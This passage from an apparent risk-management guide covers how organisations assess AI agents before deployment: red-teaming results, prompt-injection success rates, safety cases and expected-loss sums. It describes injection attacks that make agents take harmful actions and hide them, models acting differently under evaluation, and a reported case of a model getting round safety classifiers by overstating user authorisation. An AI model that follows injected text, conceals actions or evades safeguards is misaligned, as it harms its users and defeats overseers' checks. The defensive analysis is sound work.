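Even naming the model can be difficult because an agent may use more than one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safety classifiers that can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which then answers instead. This happened in 23% of runs in one set of prompt injection tests, and in roughly half of the coding runs. A purchasing agent would probably trigger the classifiers less often, but a customer who writes only "Claude Fable 5.1" in the system description may still have left out a model that does part of the work. The description should also specify who will tell the signer when the vendor changes the model.

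Agents are less predictable than password locks, so they have to be assessed differently. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, so an assessor who tries an attack once and sees it fail has learned very little. The assessor needs to repeat the attack and report how many times they tried it, how often it worked and under what conditions.

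The list of weaknesses needs the biggest change, since it is designed for weaknesses that staff can fix by some date. If David C is right about prompt injection, nobody can promise to fix it by a given date, and entering a deadline for it would be a formality. Keeping two lists would be more honest. One would hold the weaknesses the team can repair, with deadlines. The other would hold those that nobody knows how to repair, each with the safeguard that contains it and a review date. The second list deserves closer reading because the signer accepts everything on it for as long as the agent runs.

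### The inventory of tools and permissions

An inventory lists every tool, account and permission the agent has. It takes little work to make and is probably the most useful document in the package, because it narrows the risks the signer has to consider. If the agent has no way to send money, the signer can be sure it won't send any even if an attacker fools the model, a certainty that no test of the model's behavior can provide.

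The organization's own engineers should compile the inventory from the live configuration. A vendor's product page lists what the agent is for, which is often much less than what it can do.

Inventories can mislead people who read the tools' names without considering what each tool reaches. "Email: read and send", for example, also gives the agent access to any password-reset links that the company's other systems send to that mailbox. Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Anthropic similarly warns in the Fable 5.1 system card that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed, and that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. A signer can check an inventory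 for these combinations in a few minutes without technical training.

An inventory also goes out of date. Some agents load new software packages while they run, and attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of legitimate ones. The six agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and a registry of agents that staff regularly compare with the agents actually running. They also recommend that systems deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The signer should ask whether software enforces the inventory this way, because otherwise it only records what an engineer believed when writing it.

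### What a large public red-teaming competition found

Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it as an adversary would. The best public red-teaming evidence comes from a three-week competition in late 2025, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. The institute and NIST's AI standards center, CAISI, commented on the scenarios and scoring. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 leading models.

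In each scenario, an agent was doing a routine job and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. For example, an email assistant might be looking for urgent messages while the participant tried to make it mark a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as shopping or banking functions, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. Four scenarios were from a preliminary round that the organizers left out of the main results.

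An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI model graded the reply. The organizers required concealment because people tend to read an agent's last message and not its long log of actions.

The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and they hijacked every model at least once. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. More capable models were only slightly harder to hijack on average, and the difference could easily have been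 due to chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

The headline rates are too high for most real situations because participants could see the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that many products place around a model. But the rates are too low for a signer who cares about the harm whether or not the user notices it, since a fraudulent payment costs the same even if the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, and then revealed it in almost half of those cases. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3% of attempts.

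The success rate also depends on whether it covers every attempt or only submitted attacks. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and the rates include all of these tries. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts, but in 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants thought good enough to submit. Either figure is legitimate, but a signer comparing two red-team reports has to check that they use the same denominator.

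Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its three Claude models were among the best performers, so a skeptic might question the results. Tilting them would have been hard, because the organizers hid the models' names from participants and shuffled them for each person, and programs did most of the checking. But the organizers could not control how much effort participants put into each model, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

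The competition is good evidence that no model is immune and that some are much harder to hijack than others. It can't show how often attackers would hijack a particular company's purchasing agent, with its own tools and suppliers. For that, the company needs a red team to attack the agent as configured, in a copy of its real environment. The team's report should state how long it tried, how skilled its members were and what access they had. A signer who sees only "no successful attacks" can't tell whether two generalists tried for an afternoon, which would be very weak evidence, or specialists tried for a month.

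### Attack success rates for current models

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan also collects the better attacks into a fixed benchmark that it can run against any new model.

In September 2026, Anthropic published benchmark results for Claude Fable 5.1. A single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of succeeding. For Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 tries, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection but with Anthropic's general safety classifiers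 on. It tested competitors through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The comparison therefore isn't perfectly even, but the differences are large enough that this probably doesn't change the order much.

These rates vary a lot with the kind of work. After 15 tries, Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. The gap was even wider for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, attacks on it in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Newer models have overtaken these results, but a signer still learns almost nothing from a coding score about an agent that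 will click through accounting software.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and vendors now replace models every few months. The signer should therefore look for attack success rates for the exact version the agent will use, on the kind of task it will do, measured after one attempt and after many. Estimating the number of incidents from these rates also requires knowing how often attackers try.

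### Why fixed tests understate an attacker who adapts

A fixed test contains existing attacks, usually written against a different model. A real attacker can study the agent, see what fails and try something else. A low attack success rate on a fixed test therefore shows that the agent resists most of those existing attacks, which is useful but much weaker evidence of security than most readers assume.

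When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, down from 5.5% for its predecessor. By September, Anthropic was reporting 4.8% for the same model. Gray Swan had since updated the benchmark, and Anthropic's report included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. Some test conditions also changed, but the new attacks are the most likely reason the rate more than doubled.

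The September figures may also make the models look more secure than they are. Anthropic acknowledges that models do worse on the benchmark if participants attacked them in the competitions, because participants tailor attacks to their targets. It therefore reports only on models that had not been targets. This allows a fair comparison between models, but every low score belongs to a model that no participant had yet tried to break, and attackers will have unlimited time to try once it is on sale.

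How well attacks transfer from one model to another also matters. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks, none of the ones that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time. A strong model can therefore get an excellent score on a test made up of attacks that only work on weak models. Gray Swan tries to avoid this by choosing attacks for its benchmark that transfer well. An attack that works on the strongest model often works on its rivals too, which should worry a company that plans to use one vendor's model to check another's.

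The signer should be equally cautious about an attack success rate of zero. The Decoder also reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. That is a better result than a buyer could have found a year earlier, but Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily defeat defenses with reported attack success rates of zero. Before relying on a zero, the signer should ask whether the testers could revise their attacks after seeing them fail, and how long they kept trying.

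Public testing is getting closer to what customers run. In November 2026, Reflection and other developers were sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan challenge against production agent harnesses, meaning both the model and the working software around it. A buyer should learn more from the results than from model scores, although the buyer's own permissions and data will differ from those tested.

### The developer's model report

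Most large developers publish a report, often called a system card or model card, when they release a model. Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers dangerous capabilities, misuse, prompt injection and the model's tendency to act against instructions. No customer could afford to do this work. Developers can also examine things that outsiders can't, such as training data and the model's internal workings.

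However, developers don't consider a customer's own tools when they decide to release a model or report on it. They also choose their own tests and settings, so customers can rarely compare two companies' reports directly. A model can also score well on one danger and poorly on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But when Anthropic ran it without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests from its own users at the lowest rate of the models compared. A company worried about attacks through strangers' emails should care most about the injection results, while one that gives an agent to thousands of employees should also look at the refusal rate.

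Developers' overall verdicts involve more judgment than a reader would guess from the tables of numbers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic's decisions about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are "a function of vibes". He thinks most of the decisions are good, but objects that Anthropic gathers many results without making clear which higher number would have changed its mind. A signer can avoid this problem by writing down, before the red team starts, what result would stop the deployment, because people easily explain away a bad number once a launch date is set.

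These assessments also change. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Someone who had approved an agent in the spring based on the earlier estimate would have needed to know about the change.

### Questionnaires and certificates

Large buyers send vendors long security questionnaires, which the vendors' staff fill in. The questionnaires are good for learning basic facts, such as where the vendor stores data, and for getting written promises that a contract can repeat. They are poor evidence of how an agent behaves. A vendor whose filter blocks a few suspicious phrases can truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you protect against prompt injection?" Buyers get better answers by asking for things they can check: the model version, the list of actions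 the agent can take without approval, and the latest red-team report, including the number of attacks attempted.

A certificate at least means that someone other than the vendor has done an assessment. However, the vendor normally pays the assessor, an arrangement that also caused problems in cloud computing. The signer most needs to know exactly what the assessor examined.

SOC 2 is the report that business software vendors most often show to customers. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria from the American accountants' professional body. Every report covers security, and the vendor may add other categories, such as confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A good Type 2 report is solid evidence that the vendor removes the accounts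 of departing employees and monitors its servers. None of the criteria require the accountants to find out whether a stranger's email can take over an agent. The report may also have been written for a product that had no agent, so the signer should read the system description at the front. The signer should also read the section on what customers must do themselves, since the auditor's opinion assumes that they do it.

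ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organizations manage AI. An auditor checks that the organization has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses the risks of its AI systems and corrects problems. A vendor with this certificate is more likely to have someone who will respond when an agent misbehaves. But the certificate covers how the vendor manages AI, not its products. A vendor with an excellent review process could still sell an agent that is easy to hijack, if it had assessed that risk and accepted it.

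AIUC-1 is one of a few newer schemes written for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, data protection and accountability, and it combines an audit of the vendor's practices with repeated adversarial testing of the agent. This comes much closer to what a signer wants to know. The link with insurance also helps, because an insurer loses money when a certified agent fails. However, the scheme has a short record, a private company controls it, and regulators do not have to recognize it. The agent is also tested as the vendor configured it, so if the buyer connects it to a payment system, the certificate provides no useful evidence about that connection.

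A certificate is therefore most useful for the ordinary parts of the system, which the signer's staff would otherwise have to check one vendor at a time. They can then put that effort into testing the agent.

### Trial runs

In a trial, the agent does real work for a limited time under close supervision. A cautious company starts by letting the agent propose actions that staff carry out themselves. It then lets the agent act with approval, and later lets it handle small matters without approval. The six agencies recommend this kind of phased deployment, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or withdraw the agent's access.

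Trials are the best evidence of how an agent handles ordinary work. They show how often it picks the wrong supplier, which invoices it has trouble processing, and whether staff read its proposed actions before approving them. A model report can't provide this information. Those running the trial should keep the rejected proposals as well as the successful ones, because the rejections show what the agent would have done without review.

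Trials reveal little about attacks, since there may not be any during the trial. They are also too small to catch rare failures. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At a rate of one in 10,000, a trial with 500 responses would have less than a 5% chance of including such a case, while a company with hundreds of thousands of responses a month would have such cases regularly.

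The team that runs a trial usually wants it to succeed, and may choose easy cases and its most careful staff. A signer should ask who chose the cases. It also helps to slip in some difficult ones, such as a duplicate invoice or a supplier whose details don't match.

### Why agents may behave differently in live use

All tests rest on the assumption that the agent will behave the same way in live use. This is mostly true of ordinary software, and when it isn't, the cause is usually a difference in setup that an engineer can find. Test and live setups can differ for agents too. In many of the competition's scenarios, an AI model simulated the tools, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios had lower success rates partly because they were based on real transcripts. A small difference in realism may therefore change the result noticeably.

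AI models can also recognize a test and change their behavior in response. ASD's ACSC and its partners attribute this to training, in which designers optimize agents to do well on key tests and the agents learn to adapt to the situation. They add that an agent may behave this way even when no evaluation is in progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. The Fable 5.1 system card says that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

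A model that detects signs of a test may be more careful than usual, so the agent looks safer than it is. It might also take risks because nothing real seems to be at stake, and then the test would exaggerate the danger. Testers can't correct the result without knowing which happened.

Testers can make tests harder for the agent to recognize by using realistic data, a copy of the company's own systems and tasks of normal length. The six agencies suggest varying the agent's autonomy and tools, the timing of the test and whether other agents are present. If changes that shouldn't matter greatly alter the agent's behavior, the test results probably won't hold in live use. After launch, staff can compare the agent's live actions with its test record.

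None of this fully solves the problem, so signers have a strong reason to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behavior. A payment system that rejects any payment over $2,000 from the agent's account will do so whether or not the model thinks someone is watching, and an assessor can check that limit as easily as a password lock. A tighter limit is usually more useful to a signer than a better test score.

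### Safety cases

By this point the signer may have hundreds of pages from six different sources and no clear idea of what they show as a whole. A safety case is meant to solve this problem. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and it later spread to other fields, such as the car industry and healthcare.

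Engineers build a safety case from a main claim, the smaller claims it depends on, evidence for each, and an explanation of why the evidence is enough. For the purchasing agent, the main claim might be that an attacker who controls the agent can't cost the company more than $10,000. The smaller claims would be that the payment system limits the agent to five payments a day of up to $2,000 each, and that staff review the payments every evening. The evidence would include the payment system's settings, test payments it rejected, and records of the evening reviews.

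Reviewers can now look for flaws in the argument. If the records show that nobody reviews payments at weekends, the agent could make payments on Saturday, Sunday and Monday before anyone looked, costing the company $30,000. A more alert reviewer may notice that the agent can edit suppliers' bank details. An attacker could use that access to redirect large payments that staff make themselves, and the payment limits would not stop this. The main claim is therefore false, and no attack success rate would have shown that. The chief benefit of a safety case is that reviewers can find such errors, and a one-page version provides most of that benefit.

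AI developers have started to write in a similar form. Anthropic's August risk report presents its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, some with several subclaims, followed by limitations. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reader who doubts this can look up the evidence for it and see which conclusions would be weakened if the claim were wrong.

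Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in safety engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI have borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. Their main complaint is about timing. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and they update it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly try to justify a finished model at release, on the grounds that testers couldn't find serious problems. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

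Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments that safety cases make. One published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. They warn that such documents can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already taken. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

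The criticism of timing is persuasive, and OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before a training run continues would partly address it. The aircraft comparison is less fair. Engineers know in detail why a wing holds, but nobody can yet explain as fully why a model resists one injection and follows another. AI developers may rely on tests partly because they lack the theory to support a better argument. That is a good reason for them to claim less, but earlier documentation alone wouldn't supply the theory. AI developers also face attackers who learn from previous attempts, unlike the birds in the bird strikes that aircraft engineers test for. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that safety and security cases have historically been separate fields.

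A company that deploys an agent is better placed than the model's developer to make the kind of argument that safety engineers want. Neither can explain the model, but the company designs everything around it. For example, "We removed the agent's ability to edit bank details in March, after the first review" is evidence from design. For the argument to be useful, the company has to start it before it settles the agent's permissions, and someone outside the project should try to find flaws in it before the signer reads it.

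### Minimum evidence by level of consequence

No standards body has said how much evidence is enough for an agent. A sensible minimum depends on the worst thing the agent could do with its permissions. A low-consequence agent might draft summaries from its department's own files but cannot send or change anything. A medium-consequence agent might write to suppliers or update records that staff can restore. An agent is high-consequence if it can move large sums, change records that other departments depend on, or decide what happens to people outside the organization. The minimums in the table are a synthesis of the evidence and arguments above, and no authority has endorsed them.

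| Evidence | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | List taken from the live configuration | The same, with software that refuses anything not listed | The same, plus an independent check of what each permission reaches, alone and in combination |
| Known weaknesses | Short list, including those with no fix | Deadlines for repairs and a safeguard for each weakness with no fix | The same, reviewed by the owners of every connected system |
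| Developer's model report | Confirm that one exists for the exact version | Prompt injection results for the same kind of task | The same after many attempts, plus results on misuse and acting against instructions |
| Vendor answers and certificates | Basic written answers on data and accounts | Certificate whose scope includes the agent, or equivalent checks by staff | The same, plus full test reports and a contractual duty to announce model changes |
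| Red teaming | Brief attempt by internal staff | Internal team attacks the agent as configured | Independent specialists who can adapt their attacks, with a failing result agreed beforehand |
| Trial run | A few days with staff checking the output | Several weeks with human approval of each action | Staged trial that starts with no power to act and includes planted difficult cases |
| Argument for acceptance | One paragraph on the worst outcome | One page of claims with the evidence for each | Safety case begun during design and challenged by someone outside the project |

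## Estimating the remaining risk and choosing to deploy, narrow or wait

Red-team tests can show how often attacks on an agent succeed. Before signing off on the remaining risk, someone has to use that rate to estimate a yearly loss and compare it with what the agent is worth. This calculation fits in a small spreadsheet and is useful even when several inputs are guesses, because it shows which guesses would change the decision.

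### Expected loss for a payment agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to read 200,000 messages a year from suppliers and other outsiders and prepare payments, which the company's bank then makes without further review. One message in 10,000 carries a prompt injection, so the agent receives 20 attacks a year, and each successful attack costs the company $400,000. The signer doesn't know p, the attack success rate for this agent. In tests of recent models, single attempts have succeeded from about 0.1% to more than 10% of the time, depending on the model and the task, so the signer tries 1% and 10% for p.

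If each of n attacks independently succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 20 attacks a year and p at 1%, that chance is 18%, and the expected number of successes is 0.2 a year, for an expected loss of $80,000. With p at 10%, the chance of at least one success is 88%, and the expected loss is $800,000.

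The expected loss of $80,000 a year at the lower rate is an average over many years. More than four years in five would cost nothing, and the others would cost $400,000 or more. A company that would struggle to find $400,000 at short notice should consider the size of a single loss as well as the average.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the company's red team attacks the agent 300 times and never succeeds. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. If p were 1%, the team would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, and less often if p were higher. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1%. Dividing three by the number of failed attacks gives approximately this upper limit, so showing that p is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attacks. With only 30, the upper limit would be 9.5%, which means an expected loss of up to $760,000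 a year.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble the attacks that the agent will meet. If the team wrote three attacks and made a hundred small variations of each, the tests may in effect count as only three, and three failed attacks show only that p is below about 63%. If the real attackers are more skilled than the team, or can adapt to what they see, then even 300 varied attempts are weak evidence of how often those attackers would succeed.

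### Comparing the options

The agent saves the company $600,000 a year. There is a 60% chance that security standards will arrive next year and force a $250,000 rebuild, so deploying now carries an expected rebuild cost of $150,000. If the company waits a year, it gets no savings, suffers no attacks on the agent and can build to the standard from the start. If later years are the same either way, deploying now is worth more than waiting only if the expected loss from attacks is below $450,000, which means p must be below about 5.6%. Compared with waiting, deploying now has an expected gain of $370,000 if p is 1% and an expected loss of $350,000 if p is 10%.

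The red team can also use this break-even rate to work out how much testing the decision needs. About 52 realistic attempts with no successful attack would be enough to put p below 5.6%. Further testing would still be worthwhile for other reasons, but it wouldn't change this decision.

The company could also have a person approve each payment. Suppose this costs $100,000 a year and stops 75% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Deployment is then worthwhile only if the expected loss stays below $350,000. If p is 10%, approval cuts the expected loss from $800,000 to $200,000, so an agent that was clearly not worth deploying becomes worth deploying. If p is 1%, approval prevents only $60,000 of expected losses. A signer who doesn't know p can think of approval as insurance that costs a net $40,000 if the agent turns out to be robust and saves a net $500,000 if it doesn't.

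Or the company could narrow the agent, for example by letting it pay only suppliers whose bank details are already on file and by limiting each payment and the weekly total. Suppose this cuts the cost of a successful attack to $20,000, but also cuts the agent's value to $500,000 because staff have to handle the large invoices again.

| First-year result compared with waiting | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
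| Deploy without approval | +$370,000 | −$350,000 |
| Deploy with human approval | +$330,000 | +$150,000 |
| Deploy a narrowed agent | +$346,000 | +$310,000 |

With these numbers, the narrowed agent is almost as good as the unrestricted one if p is low, and far better if p is high. It would pay for itself even if seven in eight attacks succeeded. The result depends on the invented figures, and a company whose payments are nearly all large would lose much more by narrowing. But the pattern is common. A limit on the loss from an attack holds at any success rate, so the signer no longer needs a good estimate of p.

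The 75% for human approval may be too high. If one message in ten leads to a payment, the reviewer approves about 80 payments each working day. At a p of 10%, only two of the year's 20,000 payments are fraudulent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes how people in this position come to trust the automated output, tire of approval requests and eventually approve by reflex. It recommends planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. In the example, deployment at a p of 10% pays only if approval stops at least 56% of successful attacks, so the company should find out whether its reviewers can do that.

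### How these sums go wrong

The weakest input is the number of attacks. A red team can measure p, but it can't predict how many criminals will write to the agent. Sending a message costs almost nothing, and attackers who hear that a company's agent pays invoices will send more of them. If one message in 1,000 carried an attack, there would be 200 attacks a year, and a p of 1% would produce the same $800,000 expected loss as a p of 10% did before. If p stayed at 10%, the expected annual loss would be $8 million for the unrestricted agent, $2 million for the agent with human approval and $400,000 for the narrowed one. The company can base a first estimate on the fake invoices its staff already receive, but those are attacks on people from before the agent existed.

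The formula also assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently. This is doubtful for a language model, since a wording that works once will often work again. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that all 20 attackers find, and that otherwise it has none. The expected loss is still $80,000, but the company now has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $8 million. A signer who sees only the expected loss can't tell this case from one in which the attacks are independent.

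Reid and colleagues point out that when an organization runs many copies of one agent, a single flaw appears in all of them, unlike in a workforce of people who think independently. Using different models helps less than it might seem. They cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that uses one model to check another's payments should not multiply their error rates as if they were independent.

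Rare, very large losses need separate treatment because an average can hide them. Suppose the payment agent also has a one in 500 chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, perhaps by letting an attacker into the whole finance system. This adds only $100,000 to the expected yearly loss, so the agent with human approval would still seem worth deploying. But if the company has $10 million in reserves, the event would bankrupt it, and savings in other years would not make up for that. Experience would give little warning, because the agent would probably run for decades without such an incident. In a paper on limits for company agents, *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Volkswagen and Scania engineers Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) draw on risk research that puts avoiding ruin ahead of improving the average result. A signer can apply this by first checking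 whether any single outcome would exceed what the organization can survive, and working out averages only if none would.

The $400,000 may also be too low because it counts only the company's own losses. If an attacker uses the agent to steal suppliers' bank details, the suppliers pay for much of the damage. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, interviewed executives who decide on security spending and found that they gave little or no thought to harm to others. In a survey for the same project, finance chiefs were less optimistic than technology and security chiefs that anyone could predict breaches or estimate their cost, so it is a good idea to have the finance department check the loss figure.

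*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that cost-benefit analysis suits safety-critical decisions poorly when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to price. One alternative it describes is robust decision making, which planners use for climate risks. They test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them, without having to agree on a forecast. The table for the payment agent is a small example of this method. The narrowed agent does well in both columns, so a signer can choose it without deciding which column is right.

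### When many small acceptances add up

Suppose a company has 30 agents, and each has a 2% chance of a serious incident in a year. Each department head could reasonably sign to accept that risk. If the agents fail independently, the company has a 45% chance of at least one serious incident. If they all share the same model and the same flaw, the chance may stay near 2%, but all 30 could fail in the same week. The 30 signed acceptances don't include either of these company-wide risks.

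Older industries have explicit limits for some risks. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, engineers commonly have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

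Ziosi and colleagues found nothing comparable for the combined risk of advanced AI. Developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with one risk at a time, and their criteria for accepting the total are often absent or implicit. Adding up the risks, perhaps with weights, is the obvious method, but it ignores how one risk can make another worse. It also requires a common scale for fraud, physical injury and discrimination, and nobody has one. Another method lets an organization accept a new risk if it has reduced a different one by at least as much. Researchers haven't settled whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out a system whose other risks are small.

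They studied companies that develop the most capable models. A business with 30 office agents has an easier problem, because most of its losses are financial and it knows which agents share a model or a payment system. But it also faces another danger they describe. Total risk can creep upward when people judge each new system only by how much risk it adds to an existing baseline. If every approval raises a company's total risk by a tenth, no single approval looks alarming, but ten of them multiply the total by 2.6.

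A board can prevent this by setting a limit for all agents together, so that each acceptance uses up part of it. It might allow $1 million a year in expected losses and no single event above $5 million. The payment agent with human approval would use $200,000 of the yearly limit if p is 10%, and the next department to ask would see what is left. The estimates would be rough, but the board could track the total risk. It would have to count agents that share a model as a group when checking the single-event limit.

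### What waiting is worth

Economists call the freedom to postpone a decision a real option, and they treat it as valuable in itself. Gordon and colleagues apply the idea to security spending with an example that three of them first published in 2003. A company can hire a security consultancy for the year at a nonrefundable fee of $1 million. The consultancy will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal odds, and the company will know which after one month. Hiring the consultancy immediately saves the company $1.44 million on average, or $440,000 after the fee.

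If the company waits a month, it can hire the consultancy only if the higher figure turns out to be right. In that case it saves $2.2 million over the remaining 11 months, or $1.2 million after the fee. Since there is a 50% chance of this, waiting is worth $600,000 on average, which is $160,000 more than hiring at once, even though the company spends a month without protection. Waiting becomes more valuable as the payoff gets more uncertain and the spending gets harder to undo.

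Gordon and colleagues use this to explain why companies so often spend on security only after a breach, when they learn what the protection would have been worth. After criminals breached Target in 2013, the retailer accelerated a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled cards and card readers. Waiting may have been rational for the company, but its customers were exposed in the meantime and had no say in the decision.

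An organization considering an agent can postpone the agent or the safeguards. The 2003 example is about postponing safeguards, which leaves the company exposed to attack. Postponing the agent avoids that exposure, so the case for delaying the agent is stronger than the case for delaying safeguards. The worst combination is to deploy the agent immediately and put off the safeguards until the risk is clearer. This can easily happen if one department buys the agent and another has to pay to protect it.

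The payment agent shows how much a short wait can be worth. Suppose the signer thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Deploying now without approval is worth $10,000 on average. The company could instead wait a month while a red team makes 300 realistic attempts. About three would succeed if p were 1% and about 30 if p were 10%, so the company would learn which was true. It would then deploy only if p were 1%, for an average gain of about $163,000 before the cost of the test.

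Waiting loses its advantage if the company has a good safeguard available. Deploying immediately with human approval is worth $240,000 on average, while waiting a month and then deciding whether approval is needed is worth about $226,000. Deploying the narrowed agent immediately is worth $328,000. Waiting for information is most valuable when the only alternative is full deployment, and it is also more valuable when the damage is permanent. A hospital has better reasons to wait than the payment company, because a bank can sometimes recover a fraudulent payment, but nobody can recall patient records that an attacker has published.

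But waiting helps only if it brings new information. In the 2003 example, the information arrives automatically after a month. The payment company would learn almost nothing from a month of live use without a successful attack, because even at a p of 10%, about 84% of months would pass without one. Waiting a year for standards may not help either, since NIST's planned controls for agents were still only concepts in October 2026. A company that waits should decide what it is waiting for and set a date to review its decision.

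Gordon and colleagues argue that if companies shared information about threats and breaches, they would face less uncertainty and have less incentive to delay. But each company would prefer to receive this information without supplying any. Reid and colleagues report that data on agent failures remain scarce, partly because companies worry about their reputations. The failures that become public tend to be dramatic, such as a coding agent deleting a live database, but the subtler ones that companies discover internally would probably be more useful to the person signing off on the risk.

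### Pressure from competitors and governments

An organization may feel pressure from competitors to deploy now. If a rival uses agents to process orders in an hour instead of a day, some customers will leave and not come back, and that loss belongs in the calculation. Suppose waiting a year would cost the payment company $300,000 in lost business, on top of the savings it gives up. The highest expected loss at which deploying beats waiting then rises from $450,000 to $750,000. At a p of 10%, the unprotected agent's expected loss would still be higher than that. The agents with approval or narrower permissions were already worth deploying, and the case for them is now stronger. Competition can therefore be a good reason to deploy an agent sooner, provided the safeguards stay in place.

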